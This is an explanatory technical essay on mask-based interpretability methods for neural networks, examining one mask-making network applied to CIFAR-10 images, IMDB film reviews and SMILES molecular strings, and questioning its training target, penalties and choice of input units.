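# Explaining image, text and molecular models with one masking method

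## Masks, models and the three kinds of data

A masking explanation shows which parts of an input a machine-learning model needs for its prediction. For example, an investigator hides part of a photograph, runs the model on what remains, and compares the new output with the original. If the model still outputs "dog" with the background hidden, the background probably mattered little. These models are neural networks, which are functions with many numbers that are adjusted during training on examples. Even the people who build a network can rarely tell from those numbers why a given input produces a given output.

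Masking belongs to a large family of methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) grouped 26 of these methods and described each by three choices: how it removes part of the input, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each part's influence. They traced the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which involves removing a factor to see whether the effect changes.

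The base model is the trained model whose predictions need explaining, and its parameters stay fixed. A unit is a piece of input that receives one weight, such as a pixel, a word or an atom. The mask is the list of these weights, each of which sets how much of its unit to keep. Some methods search for a new mask for every input. Others train a second network, the mask maker, to produce a mask for any input. *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (Phillips, Goh and Hodas, 2019) uses this second approach for an image classifier, a film-review model and a model of chemical solubility.

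*Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) notes that most research on explaining neural networks has concerned images. A method built for pixels may not keep its meaning when applied to words or molecules, because networks process these inputs in quite different ways.

### Pixels and convolution

A digital image is a grid of numbers, or three stacked grids (channels) if it has red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes the grid with kernels, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3. The kernel slides across the image, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe. At each location the network multiplies every kernel weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. The output at row i and column j is

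H(i, j) = u + Σₐ Σ_b V(a, b) · X(i + a, j + b)

where X is the image, V the kernel and u a constant. V does not depend on i or j, so the same weights apply everywhere. In the worked case in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), this sharing cuts the number of coefficients from a trillion to four million.

A 3 × 3 kernel with 1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right responds to vertical edges. Over a patch of uniform brightness, the products cancel and the output is 0. Over a patch with 9s on the left and 1s on the right, the output is 3 × 9 − 3 × 1 = 24. Later layers apply further kernels to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to larger shapes. Pooling layers in between replace each small region with its average or maximum, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. A last layer turns the resulting values into one score per class.

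A 3-by-3 kernel fits into a 5-by-5 image in only nine positions, so the output shrinks to 3 by 3. Designers often prevent this by adding a border of zeros, a step called zero padding. Such a network therefore already uses zeros to fill the space outside the image before anyone masks a pixel.

### Words and recurrence

Text has no brightness values, so a language model first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Phillips and colleagues' film-review model uses 100 numbers per word. A recurrent network takes in the embeddings one at a time. At each step, it computes a new list of numbers, the hidden state, from the previous state and the current word.

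The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is one rule for that update. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it. With x the current embedding and h the previous hidden state, the GRU computes

- a reset gate, r = σ(Wᵣx + Uᵣh)
- an update gate, z = σ(W_zx + U_zh)
- a candidate state, h̃ = tanh(Wx + U(r · h))
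- the new state, h_new = z · h + (1 − z) · h̃

The W's and U's are tables of learned weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When r is near 0, the candidate ignores the past. When z is near 1, the old state carries over almost unchanged. Suppose one entry of the old state is 0.8 and the candidate is −0.6. With z = 0.9 the new entry is 0.66, and the word has barely registered. With z = 0.1 it is −0.46. (Some textbooks swap z and 1 − z.)

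Both gates depend on the current word and everything before it, so "good" can affect the state differently after "not". A bidirectional GRU adds a second pass from the end of the text to the beginning and joins the two states at each position, so the joined state at any word can depend on the whole review.

### Molecules as strings and as graphs

SMILES is a notation for writing a molecule as a line of characters. Pyridine, a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom, can be written as c1ccncc1.

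| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | c | 1 | c | c | n | c | c | 1 |
| Role | carbon | ring mark | carbon | carbon | nitrogen | carbon | carbon | ring mark |
| Atom number | 1 | – | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | – |

The letters stand for atoms, and lower case marks an atom in an aromatic ring, a particularly stable kind of ring in which some electrons belong to the ring as a whole. The notation omits hydrogens. Neighbouring letters share a bond unless the notation indicates otherwise. Daylight's *SMILES Tutorial* explains that one can always break one bond per ring and still have a connected molecule. SMILES writes out the opened chain and uses a pair of matching digits, here the two 1s, to restore the broken bond between atoms 1 and 6. Larger molecules also need brackets for branches and signs such as "=" for a double bond.

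A molecular graph holds the same structure without arranging the atoms in a line. Its nodes are the atoms and its edges are the bonds, so pyridine has six nodes and six edges: 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. The last edge is represented like the others, whereas in the string atoms 1 and 6 are six places apart and only the digits show that they are neighbours. A molecule can also have more than one string. The manual chapter *SMILES* gives pyridine as n1ccccc1, which starts at the nitrogen and describes the same graph. Software can pick one standard string per molecule, but the order of the characters is still partly a convention.

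A string is a one-dimensional grid, so a convolution can slide along it. *Convolutional neural network based on SMILES representation of compounds* (Hirohara, Saito and colleagues, 2018) does this with 42 numbers per symbol, 21 for properties of atoms and 21 for the signs of the grammar. A mixed network puts a recurrent layer after the convolution. *SMILES2vec* (Goh, Hodas and colleagues, 2018) compares four designs, with and without a convolution, and settles on one that turns each character into an embedding of 50 numbers, applies a convolution three characters wide, and feeds the result to two bidirectional GRU layers. On pyridine, the convolution covers c1c, 1cc, ccn, cnc, ncc and cc1, along with windows that run into the padding at either end. The GRU layers then carry information along the string. A network can connect the closing 1 with the opening one only in these layers or in another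 step with equally long range. Goh and colleagues gave the network no rules of SMILES grammar and expected it to learn them during training.

Graph networks do without the string. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models follow one scheme. Each atom v starts with a list of numbers h(v) that describes it. In every round the network computes

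- message(v) = the sum, over all neighbours w of v, of M(h(v), h(w), e(v, w))
- new h(v) = U(h(v), message(v))

where e(v, w) describes the bond, and M and U are learned functions. After a fixed number of rounds, a readout function R combines all the atoms' states into one prediction. R must give the same answer whatever the order of the atoms.

A toy example on pyridine shows how far information travels. The nitrogen starts at 1 and every carbon at 0. In each round, an atom's message is the sum of its neighbours' values, and the update adds that message to the atom's old value. After one round, the two carbons beside the nitrogen hold 1 and the other three still hold 0. The carbon opposite the nitrogen stays at 0 until the third round. Distance is measured in bonds here, in characters in the string model, and in pixels in the image model.

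### The masked input

Let x be the input, m the mask and b the replacement value, which stands where a unit has gone. The masked input is

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · b

with the calculation done unit by unit. A weight of 1 keeps the unit, a weight of 0 puts b in its place, and a weight in between mixes the two. Here is one mask on a four-unit input, with two replacement values: 0, and 5, which is the average of the four units.

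| Unit | x | m | x′ with b = 0 | x′ with b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

For example, a base model that adds up its inputs would output 20 on the original, 7 on the first masked version and 19.5 on the second. The mask is identical in both cases, but the hidden units seem to matter a great deal in the first and hardly at all in the second.

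The formula comes from work on images. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used an average colour or random noise for b. They also tried blur, where the mask sets how strongly to blur each pixel. Phillips and colleagues multiplied the input by the mask, which is equivalent to setting b = 0. For a word or a SMILES character, one mask weight multiplies the whole embedding. A common way to remove an atom from a graph is to set its features to zero. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025) includes this "feature zeroing" in its comparisons on solubility and four other properties.

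A hard mask contains only 0s and 1s. A soft mask also allows values in between. In *SMILES2vec* the weights have no upper limit, so the mask can amplify a character as well as fade it.

Fong and Vedaldi described two ways to choose a mask. In the preservation game one looks for the mask that minimises

λ · (sum of the mask weights) − f(x′)

where f is the base model's score for the class in question. The first term charges for everything kept and the second rewards a high score, while λ sets the exchange rate between them. The deletion game runs the other way and looks for the smallest removal that makes the score collapse. Neither game depends on the input being a picture, and *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) takes both over for data such as sensor readings.

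### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and two kinds of quality

Once a method has produced an explanation, two measurements suggest themselves. Sufficiency concerns how well the prediction survives when the model receives only the explanation. Comprehensiveness concerns how far the prediction falls when the model receives everything else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, defined both as drops in the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. With r for the explanation,

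sufficiency score = f(x) − f(r)

comprehensiveness score = f(x) − f(x without r)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the explanation consists of three words. The model outputs 0.85 when given only those words and 0.40 when given the review without them. The sufficiency score is therefore 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Both are good results, although the standard name "sufficiency" is unfortunate because a *low* score means that little was lost by keeping only the three words.

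Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can disagree. If the review praises the film at the start and again at the end, either passage alone may be enough for the prediction. The prediction then barely changes whether the first passage is kept alone or deleted, so that passage has an excellent sufficiency score and a poor comprehensiveness score. To score a soft mask, one must first decide how many of the highest-weighted units count as the explanation. For solubility, the output is a quantity and not a probability, so the natural substitute for the change in probability is the size of the change in the predicted value.

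These scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation shows what the base model actually relied on. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what people, or experts in the field, consider relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two separate. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, yet no highlight would reflect how the model reached its output. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who could already see what the model relied on would need no explanation. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and some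 mismatch is unavoidable.

Measurements also show the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a sum inside the network, with LIME, which fits a simple model to the base model's outputs on altered inputs. Attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, out of a maximum of 1), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness (0.187 against 0.129). The two qualities may still be related, since *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them for explanations that language models write in prose, though from a small sample. Plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness at best, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and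 treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

### The argument behind a masking explanation

Anyone who offers a mask as an explanation relies, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with five premises.

1. **Inputs divide into units.** There is a sensible way to cut the input into pieces, each of which can carry a weight. Pixels, words and atoms look like obvious candidates, while the ring digits in c1ccncc1 already look less so.
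2. **Units can be removed.** Some replacement value makes x′ an input without the unit, and not merely a different input. The adding model above, with its outputs of 7 and 19.5, shows how much hangs on this.
3. **A weight measures reliance.** A unit with weight 0.8 matters more to the base model than one with weight 0.2. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a stronger assumption behind heat maps of this kind, namely that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They do not endorse it, and a GRU that processes "not good" has every opportunity to violate it.
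4. **A small set that preserves the prediction explains it.** This turns sufficiency into explanation. The review that praises its film twice is the awkward case, since two different small sets pass the test and neither mentions the other.
5. **The result can be checked.** Some test, independent of the procedure that produced the mask, can show that the explanation is wrong. A mask maker trained to preserve the prediction will tend to score well on sufficiency whether or not its weights track what the base model uses, so that score alone is a lenient test.

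The premises build on one another. Without an acceptable way to remove a unit, its weight has no clear meaning, and a test that removes units has the same problem. The premises can also hold for one kind of data and fail for another, even when the formula and training procedure are the same.

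## One mask-making network tried on images, film reviews and molecules

Goh and colleagues built the first version of this mask maker in 2017 to explain SMILES2vec, their model of chemical properties. Two years later Phillips and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, tried the approach on an image classifier and a film-review model as well. They wanted each mask to be as small as possible while keeping the parts of the input that the base model most needs for an accurate prediction.

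### The procedure

Training the mask maker on one input takes five steps.

1. Split the trained base model in two. The first part turns the input into features, which are intermediate numbers that describe it, and the second part turns the features into a prediction.
2. Feed the features to the mask maker, which outputs one weight per unit.
3. Multiply the original input by these weights.
4. Run the whole base model, both parts of it, on the masked input.
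5. Add up the error of the new prediction and a penalty on the mask, and adjust the mask maker's parameters to lower the total. The base model's parameters stay frozen.

In symbols, with e for the first part of the base model f, and g for the mask maker,

m = g(e(x))

loss = error(f(m · x), t) + λ · R(m)

where t is the target output, R the penalty and λ its strength, as in the preservation game.

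A small example shows how the frozen base model guides the training. Suppose the model is f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ and both inputs are 1, so the prediction is 3.1. With both mask weights at 0.5, the prediction falls to 1.55. Take the squared distance from 3.1 as the error and the sum of the two weights as the penalty. The slope of the loss is then −8.3 for the first weight and +0.69 for the second, so raising the first weight and lowering the second reduces the loss. The best mask weights are 0.98 and 0, which give a prediction of 2.93, slightly below 3.1 because of the penalty.

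### Optimising one mask or training a mask maker

In the example, the two weights can be adjusted until the loss stops falling. Fong and Vedaldi find their masks this way, with 300 rounds of adjustment for each image. A mask maker instead uses the same slopes to change the parameters of a network, which all inputs share. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, write both approaches as one formula, which they minimise over either the mask of a single image or the parameters of the network that produces masks.

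In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a mask-making network on 250,000 photographs. It can process more than a hundred images per second, much faster than optimising a mask for each image. They also expected better masks. A mask optimised for one image can exploit quirks of the classifier, and they show one that changes a photograph almost imperceptibly yet stops the classifier from recognising a tabby cat. It would be hard for a single network to learn such a trick for every image. To compare the two approaches, they drew a box around each mask and checked whether it overlapped enough with a box that people had drawn around the object. The trained network failed on 36.9% of images, and Fong and Vedaldi's individually optimised masks failed on 43.1%. This test measures only whether a mask is plausible. If a classifier relies on the background,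 an accurate mask should fail the test.

A mask maker adds a second possible source of error because it generalises from other inputs, whereas optimisation searches for a mask on the input being explained. If the mask maker gives a high weight to an odd-looking word, the base model may have relied on that word, or the mask maker may have produced a poor mask. Optimising the mask further for that one input can help distinguish the two. A large improvement in the loss would suggest that the mask maker was at fault.

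A network with shared parameters can also learn shortcuts. Dabkowski and Gal gave their network the class to explain, but it learned to ignore this input and always masked the dominant object. They solved the problem by supplying a false class 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask when they did. Phillips and colleagues avoid the issue by not specifying a class. Masks can still be optimised individually, as Brinner and Zarrieß (2023) do for text in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*.

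### The three experiments

**Images.** CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing. The base model, a 164-layer convolutional network called ResNet-164, classifies 94.04% of the test images correctly. Just before its last layer, it represents each image as 256 numbers. The mask maker arranges these in a 16 × 16 grid, applies a block of four convolutions, enlarges the grid to match the image's 32 × 32 pixels and applies another block. Each pixel receives one weight, which multiplies all three colour channels.

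Phillips and colleagues print several photographs next to their masks but report no accuracy for the masked images, so the experiment provides no evidence that the masks preserve the classifier's predictions. Dabkowski and Gal had already trained a mask maker on CIFAR-10, for a classifier with 92% accuracy, and they too judged the masks by looking at them.

**Film reviews.** The second dataset contains 50,000 reviews from the film site IMDB, half for training and half for testing. Phillips and colleagues cut the reviews off at 500 words and kept a vocabulary of 20,000. Their base model runs a bidirectional GRU over the review, averages its states over all words and passes the average through two more layers. It correctly labels 84.7% of the test reviews as positive or negative. The mask maker receives the GRU's state at each word, runs its own bidirectional GRU and outputs one weight per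 word. With the masks in place, accuracy falls to 81.8%.

A 2.9-point fall in accuracy corresponds to 725 of the 25,000 test reviews. The share of predictions that changed could be anywhere between 2.9% and 33.5%, because some may have gone from wrong to right while others went from right to wrong. It would be 33.5% if the masks corrected all of the base model's mistakes (15.3% of reviews) and introduced new ones in another 18.2%.

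The words with the highest weights in negative reviews are "boring", "waste", "worst", "awful" and "terrible". In positive reviews they are "best", "great", "very", "though" and "well". Individual masks often highlight whole phrases, and some of the highlighted words are less predictable. One mask gives a high weight to "mst3k", short for the television show *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, in a negative review. Another highlights "harrison", from Harrison Ford, in a positive one. The base model may well treat the actor's name as praise, but the mask alone is not enough to rule out that the mask maker learned this association itself.

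**Molecules.** The third dataset, ESOL, lists the solubility of 1,128 compounds on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. The base model, SMILES2vec, has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.846 on the test compounds, so a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about seven. The mask maker passes the character embeddings through 20 convolutional layers and outputs one weight per character. After masking, the error falls slightly to 0.831. Both chemistry studies also report that the masks agree with textbook chemistry in 88% of cases.

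Goh and colleagues list a few molecules with their three highest-weighted characters. For pyridine, c1ccncc1, these are the "ccn" at positions 3 to 5, which are atoms 2, 3 and 4 of the ring. Pyridine is symmetrical about its nitrogen, so atom 3 is equivalent to atom 5 and atom 2 to atom 6. If the mask gave equivalent atoms equal weights, it could produce this top three only through a tie. The weights therefore seem to depend partly on the direction in which the string is written.

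### What changed from one experiment to the next

| | Images | Film reviews | Molecules (2017) | Molecules (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | ResNet-164 | Bidirectional GRU | SMILES2vec | SMILES2vec |
| Mask maker's input | 256 numbers for the whole image | One GRU state per word | One embedding per character | One embedding per character |
| Mask maker | Two blocks of four convolutions | Two-layer bidirectional GRU | 20 convolutional layers | 20 convolutional layers |
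| Output function | Sigmoid | Linear | Softplus | Softplus |
| Possible weights | 0 to 1 | Any number | 0 upwards | 0 upwards |
| Penalty | L2 | Entropy | L2 and entropy | L1 and L2 |
| Result before masking | 94.04% correct | 84.7% correct | Error 0.63 (validation) | Error 0.846 (test) |
| Result after masking | None reported | 81.8% correct | None reported | Error 0.831 (test) |

The mask maker's input comes from the point where the base model is split in two, which is near the end for images, in the middle for reviews and right at the start for molecules. Phang and colleagues tested how much this choice matters for a fixed image classifier. When their mask maker received only the earliest of five layers, its boxes missed the object in 48.2% of images. This fell to 37.9% with only the last layer and 36.1% with the last two. Late features seem to help a good deal, but the mask maker for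 molecules doesn't receive any.

The image mask maker does receive late features, but in a form that makes it hard to locate objects. The last layer in Phang and colleagues' comparison is still a 7 × 7 grid, so each number belongs to a region of the image. Residual networks such as ResNet-164 instead average each feature over the whole image to produce their final 256 numbers. The order of these numbers is arbitrary, so arranging them in a 16 × 16 grid does not produce a small version of the image. The mask maker has to work out where the dog is from numbers that mainly describe what the photograph contains.

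The general description of the method in Phillips and colleagues' study specifies weights between 0 and 1. Of the sigmoid, linear and softplus output functions, only the sigmoid guarantees this. If the last layer of the mask maker computes 2 for some unit, a sigmoid turns it into a weight of 0.88, a linear output leaves it at 2, and softplus, which is log(1 + eᵃ) for a number a, makes it 2.13. For −2, the three weights are 0.12, −2 and 0.13. A negative weight from a linear output reverses the sign of a word's embedding, which is hard to describe as keeping or removing the word.

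**The penalty.** For a mask with weights m₁, m₂ and so on, the three penalties are

- L1 = Σ |mᵢ|
- L2 = Σ mᵢ² (Goh and colleagues take the square root of this sum)
- entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = mᵢ / Σ mⱼ

Four masks on a four-unit input show how they differ.

| Mask | L1 | L2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
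| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.39 |

L1 is the total amount that the mask keeps. L2 penalizes large weights disproportionately. Entropy depends only on how evenly the mask spreads its weights, so a mask that keeps all of every part of the input gets the same penalty as one that keeps a quarter of every part. A "minimal" explanation therefore keeps little of the input for images, but has a few dominant words for reviews. The entropy formula also requires non-negative weights, which a linear output does not ensure. Phillips and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this.

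The strength of the penalties matters as much as their type. Goh and colleagues pad every string to 270 positions and multiply the L2 term by 0.000001 and the entropy by 0.05. For a mask of 270 ones, the L2 term comes to 0.000016 and the entropy term to 0.28, so in practice the 2017 mask maker was penalized only for evenness. With the 2019 settings (0.001 for L1 and 0.0001 for L2), the same mask would incur a penalty of about 0.30, this time for the amount kept. In the image experiment, the penalty for keeping all 1,024 pixels is 0.10. That is about how much the usual classifier loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, rises when this probability falls from 0.99 to 0.90.

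### One method or one recipe

Covert and colleagues classify explanations by three choices, and the experiments all make the same three. Each experiment removes a unit by multiplying it by zero, examines the accuracy of the prediction, and summarises the result as a small set of inputs that maintains that accuracy. The experiments differ in the mask maker's input, the range of the weights and the meaning of "small", which the classification does not cover.

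Phillips and colleagues present the flexibility of the design as a strength, which is fair for the architecture, because a network that masks sentences can hardly be identical to one that masks photographs. But film reviews don't require a linear output or an entropy penalty, and such choices can change the result even when the data and the classifier stay the same. For example, Phang and colleagues reduced the share of missed objects from 39.8% to 35.7% by also training the mask maker on what remains outside the mask, a term that Phillips and colleagues do not use. Because the 2019 study changed the data, the output function and the penalty together, no one can tell which of them accounts for a difference between two of its experiments. The method is more accurately described as one recipe with three implementations, and a weight of 0.8 means something different in each.

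Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) had already come closer to a single method in *Learning to Explain*. They trained networks to select the most informative units for two film-review models and a classifier of handwritten digits. They also adapted the architecture to the data, but they kept the objective and the selection rule the same. The user sets a number k, and the explanation is the k units with the highest weights. They chose ten words for one review model, one sentence for the other, and four of 49 image patches for the digits. A small explanation is always one with few units, even though a word and an image patch are very different things.

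### Measured solubility as the target

Goh and colleagues describe the purpose of their mask as a "near identical output" to the one that SMILES2vec gives for the full string. Shickel and Rashidi summarise the work in the same way, as masking as much as possible without changing the model's output. The loss formula has a different target:

loss = |f(masked string) − measured solubility| + penalties

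Consider a compound with a measured solubility of −3, for which the base model predicts −2.

| | Masked prediction | Distance from the base model's prediction | Distance from the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask A | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mask B | −3 | 1 | 0 |

Mask A preserves the model's wrong prediction, so an investigator could use it to find which characters caused the error. Mask B removes or reweights those characters until the prediction is correct. The formula favours mask B, so it selects the characters from which SMILES2vec *could* predict the solubility well, and these may differ from the characters behind its actual prediction.

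How much this matters depends on the base model's accuracy. If the model is always right, the two targets, its outputs and the correct answers, are the same. The 2019 study gives no loss formula, but it repeatedly states the goal as predictive accuracy, so the correct answers were probably the target in all three experiments. The two targets would match for about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images and about 85% of the reviews. A solubility prediction almost never matches the measurement exactly, so the targets differ for nearly every molecule. The difference is probably smaller for the training compounds, which the base model has already fitted.

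The correct answer is the right target when there is no separate base model, because there is then no earlier prediction to preserve. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together on beer reviews. One selects a few words, and the other predicts the star ratings from those words alone. Their loss compares the prediction with the reviewer's actual rating and adds a penalty for the number of selected words and for breaks between them. Between 79% and 96% of the selected words came from sentences about the relevant aspect of the beer, such as its smell. A frozen model, by contrast, had already made its prediction before the mask maker existed.

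Chen and colleagues train their selector to match the base model's own output probabilities rather than the correct labels, which is the right target for explaining an existing model. During training, however, the selected words go to a substitute network that learns alongside the selector, not to the base model. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed how this can go wrong. They let the selector keep a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and the two networks still classified 96% of the digits correctly. The selector had recognised the digit itself and used the pixel's position as a code for the answer. Phillips and colleagues prevent this kind of cooperation by training their selector with the base model itself, which they freeze, but their training target is doubtful.

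Chen and colleagues also report how often predictions stayed the same after masking, which the 2019 study does not. They ran the original review model on only the ten selected words, with zeros in place of the others, and its prediction matched the one for the full review in 90.8% of reviews. This rate of agreement cannot be inferred from an accuracy of 81.8% after masking.

### Better predictions after masking

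The masks reduced the error on solubility from 0.846 to 0.831, so they must have changed at least some of the base model's predictions. Given only these two errors, the root-mean-square difference between the masked and unmasked predictions could be anywhere from 0.015, the gap between the errors, to 1.68, their sum.

Chance may account for the improvement. Goh and colleagues set aside a tenth of ESOL for testing, about 113 compounds. If the 2019 study did the same, a drop in one compound's error from 2.5 to 1.85 could produce the entire gain. Phillips and colleagues report one pair of figures and no repeated runs.

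The improvement after masking could also be real and harmless. Part of an input can mislead a model, and hiding that part then helps. Dabkowski and Gal saw a similar effect in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, without using a mask maker. When they cropped each photograph to a central rectangle with half its area and enlarged the crop to full size, the classifier's average loss fell slightly, from 1.37 to about 1.34.

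But the chemistry experiment has a more troubling explanation, because its mask maker learns from measured solubilities. With 20 layers and the whole molecule as input, the mask maker can form its own estimate of the solubility and choose weights that push SMILES2vec towards it. SMILES2vec is frozen, so it cannot learn a code the way the substitute network in Jethani and colleagues' example did. It still responds to every change in its input, though, and the tabby cat example shows how far a barely visible change can move a prediction. Weights above 1 give the mask maker more room to move the prediction. On this reading, the error of 0.831 belongs to the two networks combined, and the mask partly reflects chemistry that the mask maker learned and SMILES2vec did not.

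The film reviews are somewhat reassuring because masking lowered accuracy there, so the mask maker evidently did not add enough knowledge of its own to make up for what the masks removed. For the molecules, it could help to train the same mask maker with SMILES2vec's own predictions as the target instead of the measured solubility. Knowing the measured solubility better than SMILES2vec would then no longer lower the loss. If the masks stayed much the same and the advantage over the unmasked model disappeared, there would be stronger evidence that the original masks explain SMILES2vec. Neither chemistry study ran this experiment.

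## What counts as one input

The first premise behind a masking explanation is that the input divides into units, but the base model, the mask and the person looking at the explanation may each divide it differently. An image classifier processes separate red, green and blue values, the mask gives one weight to each pixel, and a person recognises a dog's ear. "Unit" on its own still means the piece with one weight. The model's unit is the piece the base model processes, and the human unit is the piece a person thinks in.

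An explanation is easiest to interpret when all three are the same, but they are never quite the same in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues and by Goh and colleagues.

| Input | Numbers the base model receives | Mask weights | What a person recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 (1,024 pixels × 3 channels) | 1,024, one per pixel | An ear, a wheel, the sky |
| Film review | Up to 50,000 (500 words × 100) | Up to 500, one per word | A word, a phrase, a sentence |
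| SMILES string, padded | 13,500 (270 positions × 50) | 270, one per character | An atom, a ring, a functional group |

A functional group is a small set of atoms with a characteristic effect on a molecule's behaviour, such as the OH group in alcohol.

### Pixels and words

A pixel's three colour channels share one weight, so the image mask can darken a pixel but not change its hue. At a weight of 0.5, a reddish pixel with the values (200, 40, 40) becomes (100, 20, 20). A good mask would highlight a fire engine whether the classifier recognised it by colour, brightness or outline. Three weights per pixel could help separate these cases, but the resulting mask would be much harder to read.

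A single pixel means little to a person, and a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels from its first layer on. Chen and colleagues instead assigned a weight to each square patch of the digit images. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, also divide the image into patches, so a patch can be the model's unit of input too. Patches make explanations shorter, but a patch at the edge of a dog also contains background, and its single weight applies to both.

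In text, the unit is a word, which people also find natural. Each of the 100 numbers in a word's embedding has no obvious meaning, so few people would want a separate weight for each one. The model's input can still differ from the word on the page. Phillips and colleagues replaced all infrequent words with one special token, so the base model received the same 100 numbers for every rare word and cannot have relied on the meaning of any of them. If such a word gets a high weight, highlighting the original word in the review would be misleading.

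Many language models split rare words into several tokens. Suppose a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", and the mask gives these the weights 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The word then has an average weight of 0.4, a maximum of 0.9 and a total of 1.2. If "dull" is a single token with a weight of 0.6, "unwatchable" is less important than "dull" by the average but more important by the maximum or the total. The base model doesn't determine which rule is right. One can also tie the weights of different words together, as Brinner and Zarrieß do for neighbouring words.

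### Characters that are not atoms

SMILES strings cause more serious trouble, because many of their characters do not stand for a piece of the molecule. Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group, which consists of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms:

`c1ccccc1[N+](=O)[O-]`

The string has 20 characters, but the molecule has only nine atoms, not counting hydrogens. The other 11 characters are four square brackets, two ring digits, two parentheses, a plus, a minus and a double-bond sign. A mask with one weight per character gives each of these 11 its own weight, just as it does each atom.

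The four characters of `[N+]` describe a single atom. N is the element and + its charge, and the brackets enclose an atom whose details the notation has to spell out. Suppose the mask gives them these weights:

| Character | `[` | `N` | `+` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A diagram that shows only the weight of N gives the atom 0.3. The average of the four weights is 0.45 and their sum is 1.8. The high weight on the plus sign could mean that the model relies on the positive charge, or that it uses the sign as a clue that a nitro group follows. In *XSMILES*, Heberle, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use the same example to warn that scores on the brackets and the plus sign do not necessarily show that the nitrogen atom has any influence.

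Treating each character as one input matters for the 88% agreement with textbook chemistry in the two chemistry studies. Phillips and colleagues checked whether the three highest-weighted characters included particular atoms, such as O and N in soluble compounds. A mask could put its three highest weights on `[`, `+` and `]` and fail the check, even though all three characters describe a nitrogen atom.

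Ring digits and parentheses describe how atoms are connected, so they do not belong to any one atom. They also let neighbouring atoms be far apart in the string. Octylbenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with a chain of eight more. Here are two valid strings for it.

| String | Position of the ring atom that holds the chain | Positions of its two neighbours in the ring |
|---|---|---|
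| `CCCCCCCCc1ccccc1` | 9 | 11 and 15 |
| `c1(CCCCCCCC)ccccc1` | 1 | 13 and 17 |

In the second string, the chain comes between the ring atoms, so bonded atoms are 12 and 16 places apart. The three-character convolution in SMILES2vec covers two ring atoms in the first string, in the window "c1c", but no window in the second string contains both the first ring atom and another ring atom. A highlighted stretch of string can therefore correspond to scattered atoms, and the characters for a highlighted ring can be scattered through the string.

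### Scores for brackets, digits and positions

Molecular diagrams that show explanations often leave out the characters in a SMILES string that don't represent atoms. Heberle and colleagues built an interactive tool, XSMILES, to make these characters visible. It shows a bar for every token in the string next to a diagram of the molecule. Pointing at a ring digit highlights the ring, and pointing at a parenthesis highlights the branch.

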